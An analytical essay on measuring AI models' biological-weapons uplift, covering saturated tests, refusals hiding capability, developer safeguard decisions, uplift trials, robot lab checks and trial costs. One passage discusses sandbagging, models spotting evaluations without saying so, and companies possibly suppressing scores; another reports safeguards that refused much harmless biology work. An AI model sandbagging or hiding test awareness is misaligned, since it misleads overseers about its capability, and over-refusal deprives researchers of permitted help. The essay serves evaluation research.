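When a test is saturated, a high score is only weak evidence of real uplift. If 99% of models with real uplift and 90% of the others score high, a high score raises the estimated probability of real uplift only from 10% to 11%. A low score would still be reassuring, but hardly any new model gets one.

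Additional high scores add less evidence when the tests are not independent. If five tests were independent and each had the original error rates, high scores on all five would raise the estimate from 10% to 73%. But a generally capable model tends to do well on all of them, so the fifth high score may add very little to the first. Developers often report many results together. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 alone.

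### What can make a low score misleading

A low score can rule out real uplift only if models with real uplift rarely score low. Suppose weak testing caused 40% of those models to score low, instead of 5%, while the other models scored as before. A low score would then reduce the researcher's estimate of the chance of real uplift only from 10% to about 8%.

A model can score low because testers did not draw out its full ability. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* treats test scores as typically a lower bound on what a model can do. A motivated user may get better results by adding software tools, supplying more background information or training the model further. Outside testers also have little time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the organisation received access to the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary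 findings four days later. It tested updated versions before delivering its final report on 13 November, but a determined user could spend far longer on a single project.

Refusals can also hide a capability. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists, to organisations it had approved. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, meaning the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, but it answers more biology questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk:

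| | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | 9.4% | 78.3% |

OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%, so both models scored below it. But when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%. This adjustment probably overstates what the model knows, since it would have got some of those questions wrong. But when the test is used to rule out High capability, overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it.

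A model might also score low because it recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, which is called sandbagging. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Testers can't rely on a model to mention in its reasoning that it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so, according to a passage quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.6*.

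A model can recognise a test without underperforming on it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, noticed that results on OpenAI's High-level biology tests had slipped slightly and worried about sandbagging, though he said this was more a general worry than a response to those scores. SecureBio's results give little support to the idea that the model was hiding dangerous knowledge. If it were, we would expect it to do worse on questions about pathogens. Instead, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and slightly higher on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Its scores fell on routine molecular biology and on highly specialised biology.

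SecureBio also tested versions with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. The four versions it compared all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology test, not counting refused questions. This makes it less likely that the safeguards made the answers worse, but it doesn't rule out that all the versions underperformed.

Developers' incentives are another reason for doubt. SecureBio notes that once a score can trigger costly safeguards, a company could suppress a model's performance on the test while the model's real capability kept growing. Ho and Berg suggest that outside testers may deserve more trust for this reason. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow releases. It adds that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.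 These checks could catch careless work, but both bodies belong to the organisation that bears the cost of a delay.

A missing result should never be treated as a low score. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological-risk results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, though xAI has published some since.

### How developers have decided

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards include more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights and a filter that blocks a narrow class of weapons-related answers.

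Anthropic stated that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy required them if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. In its report on the decision, Anthropic explained that the model had done clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3. Under this policy, the higher scores were enough to justify the safeguards even if they did not show that the model was dangerous.

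OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice the kind of help that defines that level. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The label therefore meant that the model might have the capability, but readers who know only the definition could easily mistake the label for a finding that it did.

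By 2026, developers were also using tests to rule out a more serious level of capability. Anthropic's CB-1 category covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare expertise needed to make new ones. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI similarly distinguishes between High and Critical capability, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of biological tests for each. In November, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High.

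The main decisions relied on different mixtures of evidence:

| Model and decision | Evidence cited | Premises left open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, ASL-3 | Exams, virology questions, expert red-teaming and trials of written plans | Fourth (only planning tested) and fifth |
| ChatGPT agent, High | Capability tests and outside red-teaming | Fourth and fifth |
| Claude Opus 5, CB-1 but not CB-2 | Automated biology tests for each level | Fourth and fifth |
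| GPT-Rosalind-6, High | Adjusted scores above the threshold on three of four tests | Fourth and fifth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, High | Biology tests, including a simulated laboratory | Fourth and fifth |

The fourth premise is about what a user can do with the model's help, and the fifth is about the other obstacles to harm. The planning trials for Claude Opus 4 came closest to testing the fourth premise because people used the model themselves, though only to write plans. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* lists these trials alongside the exams and the experts' assessments.

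Infobae reports that OpenAI cautioned that its tests of GPT-Rosalind-6 measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the ability to cause biological harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the tests included TroubleshootingBench, a multiple-response virology test and open-ended questions about protocols.

Scores also no longer separate some of the leading models. In SecureBio's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the virology test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored around 61%, nearly three times the experts' 21.6%. These results make it very hard to argue that the models can't help novices because they lack virology knowledge, but they are not direct evidence that novices would succeed.

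Developers can still rule out the higher levels because models fail some of the harder tests. Anthropic labelled one group of tests for Claude Opus 4.1 "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations". The two pandemic scientists found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at combining known biology into anything new, which is the same kind of evidence against Critical capability, although two people's judgement is a small basis for ruling anything out.

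OpenAI is also exploring tests of scientific judgement. Turner describes Bio-Probe, in which a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results supplied by seven academics, so the model can't have found them in its training text. But with so few results, a low score could partly be bad luck.

Anthropic has moved away from treating thresholds as yes-or-no questions. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on overall risk assessments, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but acknowledged that this involved judgement because the model had saturated many concrete tests. An overall assessment can include evidence that a single threshold would miss, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell which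 result would have changed the company's conclusion.

### Whether precaution was justified

Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, because the tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out.

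These two conclusions are compatible because the decision also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose that leaving a dangerous model without safeguards is 20 times as costly as restricting a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, and the safeguards would prevent the harm, restricting it is worthwhile when

20 × *p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/21, which is about 5%.

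In the earlier example, the researcher's starting estimate of 10% is already above this level. A high score would raise it to 17% without changing the decision, and only a low score could justify removing the safeguards. If weak elicitation meant a low score lowered the estimate only to 8%, the safeguards should stay in place whatever the result.

If the first mistake were only three times as bad as the second, the level would be 25%, and even a high score would not justify restrictions. People who agree on what a score means can therefore still disagree about what to do. The calculation treats safeguards as all or nothing, but a developer can choose weaker ones or apply them only to some topics and users.

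SecureBio thinks the first mistake is much worse. It argues that the cost of wrongly ruling out a catastrophic risk is far higher than the cost of a false alarm, so society has to accept more uncertainty here than it would when approving a drug. It ranks the available evidence in four tiers:

1. **Theoretical arguments** are cheap and helped to start the field, but they rarely convince sceptics.
2. **Tests run on computers** range from exams to complex simulated research. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, and much less to run on each new model.
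3. **Uplift studies in a real laboratory** are more convincing, but a study large enough to give a clear answer costs millions.
4. **Actual incidents or near-misses** would be the strongest evidence, but waiting for them could be disastrous.

SecureBio compares computer-based tests to laboratory experiments on a new drug, which come after a theory of how the drug works and before a trial in patients. The comparison shows why a cheap, imperfect test can be worth running, but nobody would approve a drug on laboratory experiments alone. It also supports acting on weaker evidence, but only with proportionate precautions.

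A study in a higher tier is not always better evidence than one in a lower tier. SecureBio itself says that a small laboratory trial may be little better than an anecdote, and that a badly designed one can fail to detect a real risk. Even an actual attack might not be conclusive. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were almost capable of an attack without AI, so investigators would struggle to show that a model had made the difference.

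Some outside experts support the developers' caution. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised OpenAI for treating ChatGPT agent as High despite lacking definitive evidence. Peppin and colleagues, by contrast, would put the burden of proof on those who claim that models increase the risk.

Precautionary safeguards can block legitimate research. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk areas, including biology, while Claude Mythos 5, for a limited group, had the relevant safeguards lifted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce mistaken refusals. The company continued to block dual-use work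 such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original restrictions had stopped a great deal of harmless work.

SecureBio's BioTIER is a set of 542 biology prompts. One part checks whether models refuse hazardous requests, and another checks whether they answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57% in early November 2026, which still left more than two in five unanswered. The test includes prompts close to the boundary of what is hazardous, so the model probably fails to answer a smaller share of everyday biology questions.

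Giving approved researchers a less restricted model means that restrictions hinder their work less, but they have to qualify first. For GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI requires an organisation to show a legitimate purpose, a credible use and proper control of access. A large drug company can probably meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory.

Another response to weak evidence is to design a test that would convince sceptics if a model passed it. In one proposed trial, novices would each have $50,000 and three months to make a relatively harmless virus, with a large reward for success. They would have to equip a laboratory and develop the practical skills themselves, and only half could use a model. This would test much more of the fourth and fifth premises than the Active Site trial, which supplied the laboratory and materials.

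If most people succeeded at the laboratory work with or without a model, the risk would be serious, but restricting models would do little to reduce it. Researchers would also have to agree beforehand on how large a difference between the two groups would justify costly safeguards. Otherwise, each side could find a reason to reject a result it didn't like.

A harder test also tends to be worse at ruling out real uplift. Suppose that only 5% of models without real uplift pass it, but 40% of those with real uplift fail. If the researcher starts with an estimate of 10%, a pass would raise it to 57%, compared with 17% for the easier test. A failure would lower it only to about 4.5%, compared with 1% after a low score on the easier test. Developers therefore have reason to keep using easier tests for models that still fail them, and to save the expensive trials for models that pass.

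## Measures closer to the risk

To cause harm, someone who succeeds at the laboratory work also needs materials, equipment, money and time, and has to keep the work secret. The fifth premise of the argument from score to risk is that a model's help removes whatever obstacles stand in the person's way. Exams provide no evidence on this, and the Active Site trial left out most of these obstacles because the organisers supplied the laboratory and everything in it.

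### Splitting a threat model into steps

Analysts can represent an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm to expect each year from one type of attack as

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm done by a successful one. To find *P*, they multiply the chances of the individual steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded. With invented numbers, a chain might look like this:

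| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Obtaining materials and equipment | 50% |
| Laboratory work | 5% |
| Release | 40% |
| Avoiding discovery | 50% |

The whole attempt then has a 0.5% chance of success. Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the total, but the lowest number has the most room to rise. If a model made it certain that the person could obtain materials, the total would rise only to 1%, whereas making the laboratory work certain would raise it to 10%. The hardest step also limits what help with the others can achieve. If a model made every step certain except the laboratory work, the total still could not exceed 5%. Tests should therefore give the most weight to the hardest step.

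The hardest step depends on who is making the attempt. For a lone novice, it may be the laboratory work. A trained biologist might manage that work but have colleagues who would notice the attempt. Chan and colleagues similarly write that a capability has no fixed level of risk, because the risk depends on context.

A chain can also be misleading if there is more than one way to complete a step. Suppose the usual method has a 5% chance of working and a model suggests another with a 20% chance. Someone who can try both has a 24% chance (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), and a test that covered only the usual method would miss most of the increase. A model could also raise *N* by persuading more people that an attempt is worth making. A laboratory trial can't measure that, because the organisers recruit everyone who takes part.

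Peppin and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse the whole chain, including access to materials and facilities, and not just a model's knowledge of biology. They also call for more precise threat models and experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. Both recommendations still look right. Their advice to concentrate on models built or trained for biology, instead of all general-purpose ones, is now less convincing. General-purpose models now beat experts on many biology tests, and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists, has the same weights as the company's general model.

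Estimating the numbers in a real chain is much harder than drawing the chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that analysts estimate the risk without AI and choose indicators, such as benchmark scores. Experts then judge how a given score would change each number in the chain, and a simulation combines their estimates into a range for the overall risk. Righetti's 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also uses experts' estimates, along with historical cases and forecasts based on comparable events.

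Both methods rely largely on judgement to link a test score to a real step. Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the models in the Active Site trial, which is a reason to be wary of such judgements. Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biology and found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold, but they learned which evidence was missing.

Test designers can also work backwards from the harm. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to rank biological risks by their outcomes, identify the capabilities behind the worst risks and only then build tests. This would discourage designers from testing whatever is easiest to turn into questions.

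### Harmless stand-ins

Trials have to use harmless organisms as stand-ins, and the results are informative only if the stand-in requires the same difficult operations as the work in the threat model. If a researcher wants to know whether beginners could grow a delicate strain of yeast but gives them baker's yeast, which tolerates rough handling, most will succeed and the researcher will overestimate their ability to grow the delicate strain. A stand-in may also be too easy because it comes as a ready-made kit or needs no special containment.

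Stand-in tasks can also be harder than the real one. Organisers may supply very little material, forbid participants from asking friends for help, or demand more product than anyone would need. Active Site lowered its threshold for virus production because even its own staff could not reach the original one with the amount of material supplied. A trial can be too easy in some respects and too hard in others, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

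Organisers can reduce the problem by having experienced staff attempt the stand-in before the novices do, and by asking specialists who know both tasks to compare them one operation at a time. This adds little to the cost of a trial, though the comparison might be too sensitive to publish. The stand-in would still leave out parts of the dangerous task, such as the need to hide the work and the possibility that a model may refuse to help.

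### Milestones instead of pass or fail

If hardly anyone finishes a long task, a trial that records only success or failure provides very little information about most participants. Suppose a task has four steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, so about 6% of novices complete all four. If using a model raises the chance at one step to 75% and changes nothing else, the overall success rate rises to about 9%.

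A trial would need nearly 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that overall difference, but about 60 to detect the improvement at the one step, provided that everyone could attempt that step. The organisers can arrange this by giving people who failed the previous step the materials they need to continue.

Milestones add little cost, because the participants and laboratory are already in place and staff only have to measure more samples. But they tempt researchers to pick out whichever step shows a benefit, so researchers have to fix the steps and cut-offs in advance. Supplying fresh materials at each step also removes a real difficulty, since a person working alone has to continue with whatever they made the day before, including any mistakes in it.

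A gain at one milestone may also have little effect on risk. In the four-step example, the model raised overall success by half. If one of the other steps had a 1% chance of success, the same relative increase would raise overall success only from about 0.13% to 0.19%. Researchers should therefore report milestones alongside the result for the whole task, and pay most attention to the milestones that few people reach.

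### People with some training

A trial with complete beginners may study the wrong people. SecureBio expects the first attackers to be people who were almost capable of an attack without AI. Such people have already learned the routine techniques that many of Active Site's novices spent weeks on.

Trials with partly trained people can also be smaller, because more of them succeed without a model. If 6.6% of people succeed without one, as in the Active Site trial, a study needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If 40% succeed without one, it needs about 130 per group. The task must still be hard enough that people in the control group often fail, or there is little room for the model to raise the success rate.

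In a post for METR, Righetti explains that researchers have mostly started with novices because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for new work than for an established procedure, and studies of dual-use research need closer oversight. Righetti thinks these problems can be solved but wants researchers to begin pilot studies now, because the methods will take several attempts to get right.

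The Amazon planning trial shows how a study can define such a group. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published the framework behind it, which requires researchers to decide before collecting data who counts as a non-expert, which parts of an attack the plans must cover, and how large an improvement counts as material uplift. For biology, they set a minimum and a maximum level of education. They invited more than 7,000 people across all four types of weapon. More than 2,000 registered, and after the team checked their backgrounds, 527 produced usable plans.

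The framework covers more of the non-laboratory obstacles than any of the laboratory trials do. In the biological scenario, participants planned for a lone attacker with a total of $7,500, and had to explain how this person would obtain resources and avoid being caught. Specialists in terrorism and security graded these parts separately from the science, which is useful because a model may help with only one of the two. In the chemical scenario, for example, the researchers found no scientific uplift, but the model's help in revising the operational side of plans came close to the threshold.

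Rules set in advance also make it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome result. When the model exceeded the threshold for radiological attacks, Amazon changed the model's training and the content filter. It then repeated the test, and the model stayed within the threshold. A one-off study could not have shown whether the changes worked.

Some of the framework's secondary criteria are too easy to meet. One of them counts a conversation as scientific instruction if any single reply contains both an instructional word, such as "steps", and a technical one, such as "gram". At least 96% of the plans written with the model met this criterion in every field, so it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a merely verbose one. The main limitations are that nobody carried out the plans and that the participants had classroom training but not necessarily laboratory training. Grading also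 takes a lot of expert work. At least four specialists read each of the 184 plans from the biology part alone, for a total of more than 700 assessments.

### Computer tasks checked in a laboratory

Researchers can avoid relying on graders by carrying out what a model or its user has written. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested written protocols this way in a wet lab, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The article reports that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for producing a virus as those using only the internet.

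This design separates the quality of the written plan from the novice's manual skill, which the Active Site trial could not do. It costs more than grading because someone has to run the experiments, but far fewer people need bench space than in the trial. The fivefold figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. An increase from 2% to 10% would mean that most novices still failed, while one from 15% to 75% would mean that most succeeded.

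*ABC-Bench*, which researchers at SecureBio and Active Site published in June 2026, tests models as agents that can write and run code. In one task, the agent has to write a script that makes a laboratory robot assemble pieces of DNA. A program checks, for example, whether the script runs and calculates the right volumes, and gives partial credit for each correct element. The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.51 to 1.00, compared with 0.20 for nine human experts.

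The experts scored low partly because of the format. They had up to five hours, but they had to do the task by programming, and several made coding errors unrelated to biology. They also worked from an earlier version of the instructions. Because the scoring gives partial credit, a score of 0.90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of success in the laboratory. The missing tenth might be the element that ruins the experiment.

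The physical check addressed this last problem. A robot running scripts from an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, a better result than in simulation.

The three successes in three attempts are less impressive than they seem. The researchers used a commercial kit and its test DNA, which the manufacturer supplies for checking that the kit works. A person also photographed the robot's work surface and told the language model where everything was. The simulation used a different type of robot, so the two success rates are not strictly comparable. With only three attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 30%.

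A few robot runs must cost far less than a trial with 153 people, and researchers could repeat them for each new model. They would learn whether a model's instructions work when a machine carries them out. With a robot, a novice may need less manual skill but would have to obtain and set up the machine, which these runs would not test.

That replacement could become easier over time. In *WetRobo* (Oikawa, Endo and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent controlled a robot arm in two laboratories by writing its own programs. It completed a simple task with a cap in both, with no training specific to either room. A robot-control model trained on demonstrations from one laboratory succeeded there but failed in the other. Handling a cap is a very small part of laboratory work, but the experiment tests whether a system can cope with a room it has not seen before, which written benchmarks do not test.

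OpenAI has gone further by letting models direct experiments. In its work with the company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 suggested changes to a cloning procedure, scientists tried them and reported the results, and the model used those results to suggest further changes. This process led to the 79-fold improvement in efficiency. OpenAI has also worked with Ginkgo Bioworks, whose automated laboratory ran experiments the model had designed.

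These projects show whether a model can learn from physical results over several rounds, an important part of real troubleshooting that nearly all written tests leave out. But they need skilled staff or an automated laboratory, and they suit problems where each round gives a quick, measurable result. A figure such as 79-fold also depends on how inefficient the procedure was to begin with. To measure uplift this way, researchers would need a second team to work on the same problem for the same time without the model.

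### Correlates of uplift

A laboratory trial gives the most direct evidence about novices, but by the time researchers publish the results, developers have released newer models. Jasper Götting of SecureBio proposes using trials to find "correlates of uplift", meaning cheap test results that predict how much a model would help people in the laboratory. He borrows the idea from vaccine research, where scientists look for a measurement, such as an antibody level in the blood, that predicts whether a person is protected. They can then estimate how well a vaccine works without waiting to see who falls ill.

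To find such correlates, researchers would start with the conversations between participants and models. Suppose a trial's records show that a model often told people to store a reagent at the wrong temperature. The researchers would write a test question about that advice, and do the same for a hundred other pieces of advice. They would then check how often people completed the relevant step after good and bad advice. They would keep the storage question if 60% of people succeeded after good advice and only 15% did after bad advice. They would drop a question about labelling tubes if the two success rates were almost the same. They would then test every new model on the remaining questions.

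Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models recommend the right DNA pieces, so more novices should end up with a workable design in the next trial. If they don't, a correct answer about the pieces is a poor guide to what happens in practice.

Records of real experiments have already provided useful test questions. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on changes scientists made to published protocols during their own experiments. Such questions are better than planted errors at reflecting the adjustments laboratories need. But they come from scientists who knew what to change, and an answer is correct if it matches the scientist's change and satisfies expert reviewers. Questions based on a trial with novices would cover the mistakes beginners make, and researchers could link them to measured results.

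Researchers could choose the wrong questions. People who received good advice may have been more careful or better at asking for it, and might have succeeded anyway. Some questions will also appear to predict success by chance. If researchers test 100 useless questions, about five will pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Active Site trial had only nine complete successes, so researchers would have to use success in individual steps to have enough data. They would then need to confirm the chosen questions with new participants.

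### Why one trial is not enough

A single trial like Active Site's could not show that even a carefully chosen set of questions has predictive validity, because it gives only one data point. A second trial with newer models would add another, but if scores and uplift both rose, that might not show that the questions predict uplift, because people's skill with chatbots and the models' general ability would probably have risen too.

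A more convincing series would vary the models within each trial. Researchers could randomly assign participants to use the internet alone, an old model with a low score, a model with a middling score or the latest model, and publish a prediction for each group before the work began. Models that anyone can download would suit the groups using older models, because no company can withdraw them. If participants with higher-scoring models did better, the passage of time could not explain the difference.

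Later trials would have to use different tasks and participants. Questions that predict success at growing cells may be poor predictors of success at assembling DNA, just as a measurement that predicts protection from one vaccine may not work for another. If the same questions ranked models correctly in three or four trials, including on tasks not used to choose them, developers would have good reason to rely on those questions between trials.

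Even then, a pattern found with weaker models could lead researchers to underestimate stronger ones. Götting warns that usefulness can jump suddenly once models pass a certain level, as it did with programming agents. Developers' incentives could also distort the scores, so researchers would have to keep the questions private and replace them regularly.

### What the measures cost

Laboratory trials cost less, relative to benchmarks, than people tend to assume. The post for METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The LAB-Bench figure is well above SecureBio's estimate for a typical benchmark.

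A benchmark costs little to rerun, whereas a trial needs people at the bench each time. But models often beat the experts on a new benchmark within months. Righetti points out that if the benchmark's main purpose was to show that models can't beat experts, the money spent on it has provided only a few months of reassurance.

Righetti adds that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so including another model is easy once the participants are there. Another model does add little to the budget, but it also leaves fewer participants for each model. Dividing Active Site's 77 model users among three models would have left about 26 people with each, far too few to compare success rates of around 5%. The series of trials described above would therefore need either many more participants or tasks that more people can complete.

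Righetti thinks the scarcest resource is people who can run such a study. Active Site's trial took the full attention of four people for more than a year. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check benchmarks, which developers would still run on every model. In periods when decisions needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously, with new participants joining as new models came out.

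This schedule works only if a developer can correct a mistake. If a company learns in March that a model it released in January is riskier than it thought, it can tighten the safeguards as long as it runs the model itself. It can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so releasing a model for download requires stronger evidence beforehand. Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters can take months to develop.

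### What the new British lab will test

The plans for the British government's AI Biosecurity Lab do not so far include such trials, although the lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the government's description, reported in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The description does not mention testing language models. The Hindustan Times reports a second objective, to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, but none of the first projects listed by the government corresponds to it.

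That could change, because further details of the lab's remit have yet to emerge (Eastern Eye, *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*). For now, the AI Security Institute is still responsible for testing models, and it will receive another £120 million for testing and research. The institute also has to cover cyber attacks and other risks, but 5% of that sum would pay for about four trials that cost as much as Active Site's.
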